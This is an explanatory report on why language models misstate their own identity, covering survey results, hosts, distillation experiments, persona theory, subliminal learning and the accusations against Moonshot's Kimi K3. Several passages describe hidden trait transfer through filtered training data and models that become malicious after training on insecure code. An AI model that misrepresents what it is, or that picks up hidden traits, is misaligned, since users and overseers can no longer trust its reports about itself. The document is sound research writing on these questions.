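The invented names measure how readily a model accepts any suggested name. If a model accepts "Claude" in 30 per cent of attempts and "Cobalt" in 28 per cent, it is mostly agreeing with the question. If it never accepts "Cobalt", its acceptance of "Claude" indicates a more specific association with that name.

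When asked whether they were a particular model, models said yes most often to Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none said yes to Mistral or Llama, although both are well known, so familiarity with a name isn't enough to make a model accept it. On the open questions, ChatGPT and Claude were the most common answers. A model may therefore agree that it is Qwen even though it would rarely give that name unprompted. A yes to "Are you Qwen?" is weaker evidence that a model is Qwen than the answer "Qwen" to "Who are you?"

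### Differences between hosts

The name a model gives can also depend on which company runs it. The researchers compared hosts that had passed the token check for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave wrong names about equally often on Anthropic's own service, the same service reached through OpenRouter, and Amazon Bedrock. On Google Vertex, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often ($p < 0.01$). Sonnet 4.6 did so slightly less often there, but that difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.17$).

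If the weights were the same everywhere, something else about Google's set-up must have affected Opus 4.8. Hidden text could still be the cause, because Parikh's billing study showed that token counts can leave out some of it.

Hosts sometimes put a model's name in the system message. According to 16x Eval, a site that tests models, OpenRouter at one point did this by default for every request so that models would identify themselves correctly. This helps ordinary users but would make a survey that asks models their names useless, since the models could copy the name from the message.

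### Wrong versions within a family

A model can identify its maker correctly but get its own version wrong. Li and colleagues cite two user reports from 2023 in which GPT-4, accessed through the API, called itself by a stale name, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

Recent models make the same mistake. Opper, a company that sells access to models, asked six models to introduce themselves with their full version and specifications, and Gemini 3 Flash called itself Gemini 1.5 Pro. The request for an exact version may have contributed to the error, because a model that had learned only the name "Gemini" would have had to guess the rest.

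In the Google developer forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user of Google's coding program Antigravity reported that Claude Opus gave its identifier as "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". Opus and Sonnet are separate lines of Claude models, so this name is borrowed rather than stale. The user argued that either such a precise identifier came from Antigravity's own records or Antigravity was secretly running Sonnet. The user also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified itself correctly.

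A reply in the thread calls the answer expected behaviour because models often guess their version from training data unless the system prompt states it. The reply adds that Antigravity always uses the model selected in the menu. A model could guess even a precise identifier this way, since programmers have to write such identifiers in their code and public code is a common source of training text. In the March survey, which excluded models with detectable hidden prompts, Qwen3 Coder Flash called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet and even gave a release date.

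Such answers can still make customers think a company has cheated them. In *[Bug] Paying $250/month for Ultra*, another user of Google's service selected Claude Opus 4.6, but the model called itself Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro called itself Gemini 1.5. The user accused Google of silently substituting cheaper models, while others on the forum doubted that the models could correctly identify their own versions. Substitution does happen, as with the service that sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick, but a wrong version name is weak evidence of it because correctly served models make the same error.

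Ian O'Byrne gives two reasons why models give outdated version names. Older names such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear very often in training text. He also argues that companies tend to leave the version out of the system prompt so that they can replace the model without disrupting the products that use it. If he is right, the prompt often omits a fact that the model is unlikely to have learned in training.

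None of the three surveys from 2026 measured how common stale version names are. The larger survey compared only family names, so GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 would have counted as correct. The March survey excluded references to a model's own family, and ZenMux compared makers. The evidence on wrong versions consists of individual reports, and people are more likely to post about a wrong answer than a correct one.

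### From test questions to ordinary use

Chatbot users won't necessarily see a wrong name in 8 per cent of answers. The surveys deliberately removed the system prompt, which often states the name in a finished product. They also gave each model about the same weight, although a few popular models handle most real conversations. The test conditions were closer to those of programmers who connect to a model directly and write no system prompt.

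Nearly all the test conversations consisted of one question and one answer, so the surveys could also miss errors that appear later. A model may behave differently after a long exchange or while working on code, and the surveys don't measure how often that happens.

An outsider also can't always be sure which model produced an answer. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their users' requests to Claude, including about 300,000 from Moonshot in ten days. If a survey's questions were among such requests, the survey would record a mismatch even when the model that answered had named itself correctly.

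The results can also go out of date within weeks. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 used the name Claude in some conversations, but SoylentNews reports that Kimi K3 no longer used it unprompted after 20 July 2026.

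## How another model's name gets into the weights

When a model gives another model's name as its own, and neither a hidden prompt nor a rerouted request explains it, the model learned the name in training. The most direct source is a set of teacher answers that contain the name. Pretraining text is another source, since it mentions ChatGPT more than any other assistant. Training examples that contain no name can also lead a model to use one, if their style resembles that of an assistant described in its earlier training data.

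### Names in the teacher's answers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a student on 100,000 of Claude's answers, and in 50 of them Claude gives its name because a user asked. Training raises the probability of "Claude" after such questions, as it does for every other word in the answers. Unless the developer adds identity data, no other example teaches the student a different reply. Fifty examples could well be enough, since only a few hundred taught Tülu 3 who had made it.

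Assistants also name themselves in passing, as in "As an AI developed by OpenAI, I can't give medical advice." DeepSeek V3 seems to have learned to do this. *some models don't identify with their official name* quotes a line from its reasoning: "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." The model could have learned this from ChatGPT's answers or from web pages that quote them.

A reader commenting on *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 study of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, points out that a developer could easily search a dataset for "Claude" and replace it with its own model's name. The reader therefore suspects that something less obvious makes Kimi K3 call itself Claude. Moonshot may just have been careless, but a model can also learn another model's name from carefully filtered data.

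### ChatGPT in the pretraining text

Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT about 950 times as often as DeepSeek. The researchers who counted these mentions also asked the 32-billion-parameter base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, who it was. It identified itself as GPT in 25.6 per cent of its answers, as Claude and DeepSeek in 4.0 per cent each, and as Gemini in 2.3 per cent.

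The model therefore gave GPT's name about six times as often as DeepSeek's, not 950 times. One likely reason is that a count of mentions includes every news story about ChatGPT, while a question about identity more closely resembles a transcript in which an assistant introduces itself. Some names are also hard to count, since "Claude" may refer to a painter and "Gemini" to a constellation.

All nine base models in the experiment except Pythia named GPT most often when they claimed an identity. Pythia is a useful exception because its pretraining text, the Pile, predates ChatGPT. The two Qwen3.5 base models also called themselves Qwen quite often, which suggests that Alibaba put identity data into their pretraining text.

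### Learning a name from answers without names

The same researchers then tested whether style alone could pass on a name. They took everyday prompts from No Robots, a public dataset of prompts and answers written by people, and left out all examples in which a chatbot plays a role. Six models answered the prompts: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The original human answers served as the control.

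A program removed every example whose prompt or answer mentioned AI or a model's identity, which was only about 1.2 per cent of the data. Most of the matches were in the prompts. The researchers kept 1,000 examples from each source and used them to fine-tune other models with LoRA at rank 8. They asked each tuned model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, without a system prompt. GPT-4.1-mini judged each model's 176 answers.

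The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. For models tuned on an AI's answers, it gives only the share of their answers that named that AI's family.

| Fine-tuned on | Calls itself GPT | Calls itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Human answers | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o's answers | 70.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answers | – | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's answers | – | 54.0% |

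One of the questions was "who do you work for lol". The model named OpenAI seven times out of eight after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic seven times out of eight after training on Sonnet 4's. A model tuned on human answers replied that it was an AI and that nobody employed it.

The human answers are the right baseline because any training on questions and answers makes a base model act more like an assistant. After training on human answers, Olmo 3 named an AI model in 62.5 per cent of its replies, up from 50 per cent, and GPT's share of those names rose from 51.1 to 72.7 per cent. GPT-4o's style can't have caused these increases, because people wrote the answers. The model had learned to reply more like an assistant, and pretraining had taught it more about ChatGPT than about any other assistant.

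Training on GPT-4o's answers appears to add 45 percentage points to the share of GPT claims compared with the untuned model. But training on human answers adds 20 points by itself, so only 25 points depend on who wrote the answers. Training on human answers slightly lowered the share of Claude claims, and the effect of Sonnet 4's answers is the full 50-point difference between 2.8 and 52.8 per cent.

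### Older names and older teachers

Most students didn't learn the teacher's exact name, and they usually named an older, more famous member of the teacher's family. The largest Qwen3.5 model, trained on Sonnet 4's answers, introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 was mentioned only 13 times in all the transcripts, 12 of them by that model.

We would expect this if the student recognizes a style from its pretraining text. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, after Olmo 3's stated cutoff of December 2024, so Olmo 3 could have learned the style of earlier Claude models from its pretraining text, but not Sonnet 4's. If the answers encoded their author's exact name, students should have output "Sonnet 4" much more often.

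Newer teachers generally passed on their names less often. GPT-5.5 had little effect on Olmo 3, and Sonnet 5 usually had less effect than Sonnet 4, except on Olmo 3. The researchers think this may be because newer models write less like the ChatGPT and Claude of a few years ago, the versions that dominate pretraining text. Age isn't the only factor, since the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 also had little effect on Olmo 3.

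Base models with later training cutoffs were more susceptible to taking on another model's name. Training on GPT-4o's answers made every base model except Pythia claim to be GPT more often. From about Olmo 3 onwards, training on Claude's answers also increased claims to be Claude, and Gemini's answers had a similar effect in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Later pretraining text contains more writing by a wider range of assistants, so a base model has more chances to learn which style goes with which name. In one document from an earlier Ai2 collection, a speaker labelled "Claude" lists reasons to take an interest in Claude. A model trained on enough documents like this could connect the name with the style of the answers.

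The trend is only suggestive, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Size seems to matter too. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 picked up more from GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 than their smaller versions did.

### Models that already have an identity

The results were much less consistent for ten models that had already gone through post-training. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss changed only in calling itself GPT more often, and a model called Inkling changed only after training on Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3.5 model changed the most. That Qwen model called itself Claude in 4.0 per cent of answers after training on human text and in 40.3 per cent after one pass through Claude's answers.

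Identity data probably accounts for some of this variation. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and the base versions changed much more. A developer may also train a model to avoid one name without protecting it against others. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites a finding by Ryan Greenblatt that when Kimi K3's reasoning mentions a maker it shouldn't claim, it mentions OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. If Moonshot trained the model mainly not to call itself ChatGPT, the model would be more likely to call itself Claude.

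The researchers used a standard, untuned learning rate. They ran each set-up only once, with a single random seed, so the experiment can't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. The 50-point difference in Olmo 3 amounts to 88 of 176 answers, so chance in the sampling of answers can't explain it. But small differences, such as Sonnet 5's two-answer lead over Sonnet 4 in the table, mean little.

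In August 2026, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* partly repeated the first experiment, using the same method with three teachers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three students (DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3.5 base model). On average, students named their teacher's family 17.1 percentage points more often than after training on human answers. Results for the nine teacher-student pairs mostly agreed with the first experiment (correlation 0.83). But training on GPT-4o's answers made the Qwen model claim to be GPT 25 points less often, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

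The repeat also showed that the human control works well for a base model but less well for models that already have an identity. Human answers strongly weakened the existing identities of DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss, while AI-written answers weakened them less. Since gpt-oss already calls itself ChatGPT, part of the apparent effect of GPT-4o's answers may come from preserving this habit better than human answers did.

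### Is it the style or the writer?

To test whether style was responsible, the first group of researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" style, without formatting. A list of territories by country became sentences such as "Brazil have many cities." The content stayed roughly the same, but the answers no longer sounded like Claude.

The researchers tested the caveman answers on the three post-trained models that had responded most to Sonnet 4's original answers. In two of them, nearly all of the effect disappeared. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the original answers had raised the rate of claiming to be Claude by 66 percentage points, and the caveman answers still raised it by 28. So the style matters a great deal, but DeepSeek also seems to respond to what Claude includes in an answer.

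The August study separated style from authorship in a different way. It had each of the three teachers imitate the other two, for example by asking Gemini to answer as Claude would. Half of the tests used a prompt that named the model to imitate, and the other half used one that gave three of that model's answers without naming it. The study fine-tuned three students for each of the 12 combinations of teacher, imitated model and prompt type, which produced 36 fine-tuned students.

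The researchers measured the imitation with a classifier, a small network trained to tell the three teachers' answers apart. It was right about 82 per cent of the time on answers it hadn't seen. The imitations moved its scores towards the imitated model by 13.7 percentage points on average. The students picked up much of this change, and the scores for their answers to ordinary questions moved 10.6 points in the same direction.

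A student could write more like Claude and still call itself Gemini. Claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2), while claims to be the model that had actually written the answers stayed 17.7 points above the human control. Students whose writing changed more were no more likely to adopt the imitated model's name.

This contradicts only the simplest version of the style explanation. The imitations were incomplete, and in 35 of the 36 cases the classifier still rated the student's writing as most similar to the real author's. A student may adopt the name that best fits the overall style, in which case a partial imitation wouldn't change the name. Or the name may depend on features the classifier didn't detect and the teachers couldn't disguise.

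The caveman test can't show whether the change in style made Claude's name disappear, because the test also changed the writer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the final text, so the name might have disappeared because Claude was no longer the author. A better test would have Claude write in several very different styles.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When Gemini imitated Claude after a prompt that named Claude, the balance between the two names in DeepSeek's answers moved 28 points towards Claude. The prompt with three anonymous examples changed DeepSeek's writing more but moved the balance only 16 points. This fits the idea that DeepSeek responds to more than the surface of the text.

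### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains how a model that learns another model's style could also pick up its name. The characters that a base model can write include real people, fictional robots and earlier chatbots. According to this theory, post-training works like evidence about which of them the assistant is. Each training example strengthens the characters that would probably have written it and weakens the others.

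We can write this as a simplified form of Bayes's rule. If $c$ is a character and $y$ is the answer to a prompt $x$, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c).$$

After training on human answers, Olmo 3 claimed to be GPT about 16 times as often as Claude. Suppose Claude would be 50 times as likely as ChatGPT to write a given set of training answers. The odds would then change from 16 to 1 in favour of ChatGPT to about 3 to 1 in favour of Claude, even if no answer contained either name. This calculation illustrates the idea, though Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as literally working this way.

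Much of the evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly broad effects. Models trained to put security flaws into code without being asked also began to talk about harming people. This didn't happen when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. The difference would make sense if training teaches a model what kind of character to play, because someone who writes bad code on request isn't necessarily malicious. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states.

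Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on German answers. So a model can act on a description of an assistant in its training data, without examples of the behavior. It would have to do the same to learn to be ChatGPT from web pages.

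Some mistaken self-descriptions seem to come from human characters. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers probably didn't train their models to say these things, but people often write them.

Evidence from inside the networks also indicates that post-training reuses much of what the base model has learned about people and characters. Most of the features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts) found in post-trained models already exist in the base model. In one comparison, fewer than 1 per cent were specific to the post-trained version. Researchers have also found an internal direction in both kinds of model that distinguishes helpful, professional characters from others.

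The main objection is that the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. Most insecure code comes from ordinary programmers who are careless or in a hurry. If training on it had made models careless but not malicious, the theory would have seemed to explain that too. The opposite result would have been harder to explain in the experiment with bird names, since few modern writers use such names. Even so, a prediction made in advance would be much better evidence.

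*Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* shows why the theory doesn't tell us which name to expect a student model to use. Before the experiment, a supporter of the theory could reasonably have expected a student trained on imitations of Claude to call itself Claude. When it didn't, the researchers could still fit the result into the theory by supposing that training had changed the character's tone but not its name.

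Tests in the opposite direction, of whether a name changes a model's style, gave mixed results. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* told GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that they were Claude, then counted certain phrases in their answers to scenarios that tempted them to lie. GLM's use of "I appreciate" rose from 11 to 61 per cent of answers, although the real Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in only 1 per cent. GLM had apparently learned a stereotype of Claude that didn't match the real model in these scenarios. Kimi K3's style hardly changed, even though it had called itself Claude unprompted in 4 of 10 earlier answers. A model can therefore learn a name without learning a separate character to go with it. The Qwen model that used Claude's name, for example, kept its own political positions.

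### Subliminal learning

The transfer of a name through text that never mentions it resembles an earlier finding, subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the standard experiment. A prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

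Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, explained it by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Suppose both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and learning to love cats moves the teacher a short distance to $\theta_0+\Delta_T$. For some input, let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the network's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and

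$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. Copying the teacher's numbers can also move the student toward the teacher's preference for cats. This guarantee would not hold if the student started from different weights, because its matrix $J$ would be different.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared weights help subliminal learning a lot but aren't necessary. They worked with small base models and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, this fell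 to 14 per cent. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 2.5 points across the two families.

Borrowed names appear to spread by a different mechanism from the animal preferences that models can acquire from lists of numbers. Training on Claude's answers changed how often DeepSeek and Qwen models gave particular names by tens of percentage points, although these models come from different developers. The effect also depended on what the student had read. Pythia can acquire an animal preference from numbers, but training on GPT-4o's answers didn't make Pythia call itself GPT, presumably because it had never read about ChatGPT. The training answers in the name experiments also had a visible style, whereas lists of numbers have no obvious connection with animals.

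The two effects might still share a weakness. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen model with its usual prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the same prompt but only 12.9 per cent without it, close to the 8.9 per cent for a model without this training.

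Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. But both experiments on names used only LoRA at rank 8. Full fine-tuning on the same answers might pass on a name more weakly or more strongly.

### What remains after the names are gone

Deleting every "Claude" from a set of saved answers removes the most direct way for a student model to learn the name. The formatting, favourite phrases and choice of content remain, and a student trained on enough text about Claude can still connect them with the name. Replacing "Claude" with the student's own name would help more, because the edited answers then train the student to give that name. How well this works depends on how many such examples there are and how strongly the rest of the data favour "Claude".

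The problem is worse when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested this with a teacher that preferred bears. The student wrote continuations of ordinary web text, and the researchers removed any that contained "bear" or related words. The teacher supplied only its probabilities for the next token at each position. The student still acquired the preference, because words related to bears were among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were among the untuned model's.

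The researchers then removed 43 tokens for animal names from the calculation. This made the transfer of the preference much weaker but didn't eliminate it when teacher and student had started as the same model. Some related words may have remained in the calculation. A developer who tried to hide Claude's name this way would have the same problem with "Anthropic", "Sonnet" and every other word that tends to appear near it.

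## What a borrowed name shows about training and behaviour

When Kimi K2.5 introduces itself as Claude, people tend to conclude that Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs and that it will behave like Claude. Companies and governments are now in dispute over the claim about training. Whether the model behaves like Claude also matters to anyone who would trust a model more or less because of the name it gives.

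### From a name to the training data

The argument about training needs four premises:

1. The model under test wrote the answer, not another model behind the same service.
2. The model learned the name in training and didn't copy it from a prompt.
3. It learned the name from text that Claude wrote.
4. The developer collected that text in order to train on it.

Anyone who can download the weights and run them privately can rule out a substituted model or a hidden prompt, but will find it much harder to establish where the name came from.

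A model can pick up another model's name from pretraining text, without any distillation. When Spark sent users to OpenAI's website, iFlytek said this was because developers train on overlapping public data, which contained OpenAI's links. Li and colleagues add that a model may fall back on its pretraining text if nobody has taught it what it is. According to *some models don't identify with their official name*, almost all models called themselves ChatGPT early on because they had no other evidence of what a real AI assistant was like. Newer training text describes several well-known assistants, so a model has more names to fall back on. If a model picked up "Claude" from web pages that quote Claude, it learned the name from Claude's writing, but its developer may never have tried to collect that writing.

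A model can also infer a name from style, as Olmo 3 did after training on 1,000 of Claude's answers that contained no names. The researchers consider direct questions about identity weak evidence of distillation because the pretraining mix affects the answers, a little tuning on tone can bring out a name, and post-training can suppress it. Still, Claude did write the 1,000 answers. In the August study, models fine-tuned on one teacher's imitations of another were hardly more likely to claim to be the imitated model. So even a name that a model picks up from style is some evidence of who wrote the text it was trained on.

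The absence of a borrowed name is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on another model's output, because post-training can hide the name. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, calls itself Claude in only 0.6 per cent of answers as released. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, in the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured. If the allegation is right, a model can learn a great deal from Claude and almost never call itself Claude.

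Claude models sometimes call themselves Qwen or DeepSeek in Chinese, so anyone who treats Kimi's use of "Claude" as proof of distillation should also conclude that Anthropic trained Claude on Qwen's and DeepSeek's outputs. Some of Anthropic's critics do say this, but Chinese web pages that quote those assistants would explain the errors just as well.

When Kimi K2.5 gets its name wrong, it nearly always says "Claude". If it had learned the wrong name only from ordinary web text, we would expect it to say "ChatGPT" fairly often, since ChatGPT is by far the most mentioned assistant. Claude's outputs are therefore a more likely source, unless Moonshot specifically trained the model not to say "ChatGPT".

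### A worked example

Bayes's rule shows how much a name should change our minds. Let $D$ mean that a developer fine-tuned a model on Claude's answers, and let $c$ mean that the model calls itself Claude when asked. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid c)}{P(\text{not }D\mid c)}=\frac{P(c\mid D)}{P(c\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}.$$

In the experiment on answers without names, Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude in 40.3 per cent of its replies after fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and in 4.0 per cent after fine-tuning on human answers. The ratio is about 10, so one reply of "I'm Claude" multiplies the odds of $D$ by about 10. Any other reply multiplies them by 59.7/96.0, or about 0.62.

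| Probability of $D$ before asking | After "I'm Claude" | After any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 3% |
| 20% | 72% | 13% |
| 50% | 91% | 38% |

A claim to be Claude changes the probability a lot, while any other answer changes it much less.

These numbers apply to one model and one training recipe. In the Olmo 3 base model, the same comparison gives a ratio of 19 for Claude's name but only 1.5 for GPT's, because Olmo 3 often called itself GPT even after training on human answers. "I'm ChatGPT" is therefore much weaker evidence than "I'm Claude". The Qwen comparison is also flawed if Anthropic's allegation is true, because the model in the human control would have learned from Claude before the experiment began.

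In real cases, training on human answers isn't the only alternative to distillation. Suppose that, among developers who never collected Claude's outputs, one in five has a model that says "Claude" 20 per cent of the time because of its pretraining text, and the others' models say it 4 per cent of the time. The average is 7.2 per cent. Suppose also that half of the developers who did distil Claude have trained the name down to 1 per cent, which brings their average to about 20.7 per cent. The ratio between the two groups then falls from 10 to 2.9. Someone who initially thought distillation was 20 per cent likely should now think it 42 per cent likely, not 72. The proportions are hypothetical, but they show that an accuser can't simply reuse the ratio of 10.

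Asking the same model again doesn't solve this problem, because all its answers come from the same weights. If we wrongly treated ten answers as independent, four claims to be Claude and six other answers would give a ratio of about 600. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of how often this model says "Claude", but not of how often models that never learned from Claude's outputs do.

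### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 17 July, in the study that compared it with GLM 5.2, K3 was asked ten times who it was, with an empty system prompt. It answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times. None of the other six models in the study claimed another model's name unprompted, and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, called itself GLM all ten times.

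Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 at about the same time and found a lower rate. K3 reportedly called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers (15 per cent), while the Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never did in 48 answers each. Most of K3's claims came from a single phrasing of the question, so they are weaker evidence than seven claims spread across different questions. The difference between 15 and 40 per cent isn't surprising, given the different questions and small samples. The 40 per cent figure comes from only ten answers, which are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent.

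Greenblatt also used prefill, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. K3 then produced dated identifiers for Claude models, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models don't describe themselves this way. Programmers use these identifiers to select a model, so the identifiers appear in records of API requests but rarely in chats. Some people infer that Moonshot trained K3 on such records, but K3 could also have learned the identifiers from public code. One online account of the probes claims that K3 produced identifiers only for Claude, not for other companies' models. If that is true, the case for API records would be stronger.

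By 20 July, K3 was calling itself Kimi in all ten answers to the direct question, and the researchers found no claims to be Claude in 40 answers across four repeated tests. If K3 had still been claiming to be Claude 15 per cent of the time, the chance of getting no such claims in 40 answers would have been about 1 in 670. The researchers suspect that Moonshot fixed the problem on its servers, perhaps with a hidden prompt or a filter. K3's training history was the same on both dates, but someone who tested it only on 20 July would have seen no sign of Claude.

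### The accusations against Moonshot

Anthropic has a different kind of evidence from its own customer accounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* puts the number of fraudulent accounts at about 24,000. None of the three companies had responded publicly when that article appeared.

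The accusation relies partly on the accounts' prompts, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes as different from normal use in volume, structure and focus. In the same statement, Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting chip exports to China. Anthropic is therefore the main source of evidence for the accusation and also has a commercial and political interest in the outcome.

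The White House has also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a newer Anthropic model, to develop K3, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian-language news report. China's commerce ministry says accusations of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies have no factual or legal basis, and has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against the companies. The ministry was answering American security agencies on behalf of the whole industry, so its denial doesn't address the details of K3's training.

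In September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had passed some users' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as Kimi's. Most of the requests it counted went to Claude Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026.

This allegation complicates the evidence from K3's name. If Moonshot passed the questions of 17 July to Claude, then Claude correctly answered "I'm Claude", and the answer isn't evidence of what K3 learned. A change in routing could also explain why the name disappeared three days later. However, the dated identifiers count against this explanation for Greenblatt's results, because real Claude models don't give them. The surest test is to run K3 on a private computer and ask it there. Anyone with enough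 hardware could do this if Moonshot releases the weights by 27 July, as it promised.

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek looked for text in incoming requests that showed a customer was using a coding program such as Claude Code, then sent some of those requests to Claude Opus. A survey that only asks "Who are you?" wouldn't contain such text, so this forwarding probably doesn't explain the wrong names that surveys have recorded for DeepSeek models.

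Some commentators accept that distillation took place but doubt that it fully explains K3's abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, considers distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it. He notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is exactly on the trend for Chinese models. He also thinks K3's very large size, 2.8 trillion parameters, explains many of its gains. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, doesn't think distillation can explain away K3's performance either.

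K3's weaknesses have also led to speculation that it learned mainly from Fable. One tester found that K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security tests, even though it codes well. Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a model trained mainly on its outputs would have seen few good examples of them. Others pointed out to thezvi's readers that Moonshot may instead have left such tasks out of the training data, or that K3 may be weaker at difficult reasoning in general.

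If Anthropic's account records are accurate, Moonshot very likely trained on Claude's outputs, whatever name K3 outputs for itself. The name is much weaker evidence of this, and neither the name nor the records can establish how much Claude's outputs influenced K3.

### What different outputs rule out

Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that wrong names come from hallucination, in which a model makes up a false answer, and not from copying. They compared how often different models produce each possible answer to the same prompts (their output distributions). These distributions were consistent across versions of one model but differed between unrelated models. Li and colleagues reasoned that if two models produce clearly different answers but one uses the other's name, neither is a copy of the other.

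This is good evidence against users' suspicion that Spark was ChatGPT with another company's label. A relabelled model would give the same distribution of answers as the original, apart from any effect of a new prompt or settings. A lightly fine-tuned copy would also be hard to disguise if versions of one model stay as similar as the study found.

It isn't good evidence against partial training on another model's outputs. Suppose a student's distribution of answers is $p$ before distillation and the teacher's is $q$. If training makes the student answer like the teacher in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, its new distribution is $p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon q$. The difference from the teacher is then

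$$p'-q=(1-\varepsilon)(p-q).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the student is still 98 per cent as far from the teacher as before. If the 2 per cent includes the answers to "Who are you?", the student will give the teacher's name every time and still pass as an unrelated model. Real training doesn't mix answers this neatly, but a small amount of training can have a similar effect. After one pass through 1,000 of Claude's answers, Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude ten times as often as the human control, but it didn't pick up Claude's views on Taiwan.

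"Hallucination" also describes the error without explaining its cause. A model might call itself Claude because it read Claude's transcripts on the web, because its developer bought a million of Claude's answers, or because it was guessing. The claim is false in all three cases, and the study's comparison can't distinguish between the causes.

The study's list of controversies includes a kind of copying that neither a model's stated name nor its output distribution would reveal. In 2023, a developer noticed from the structure of Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, that the company had used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA without crediting Meta and had renamed two of its tensors (tables of weights).

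### Better evidence of distillation

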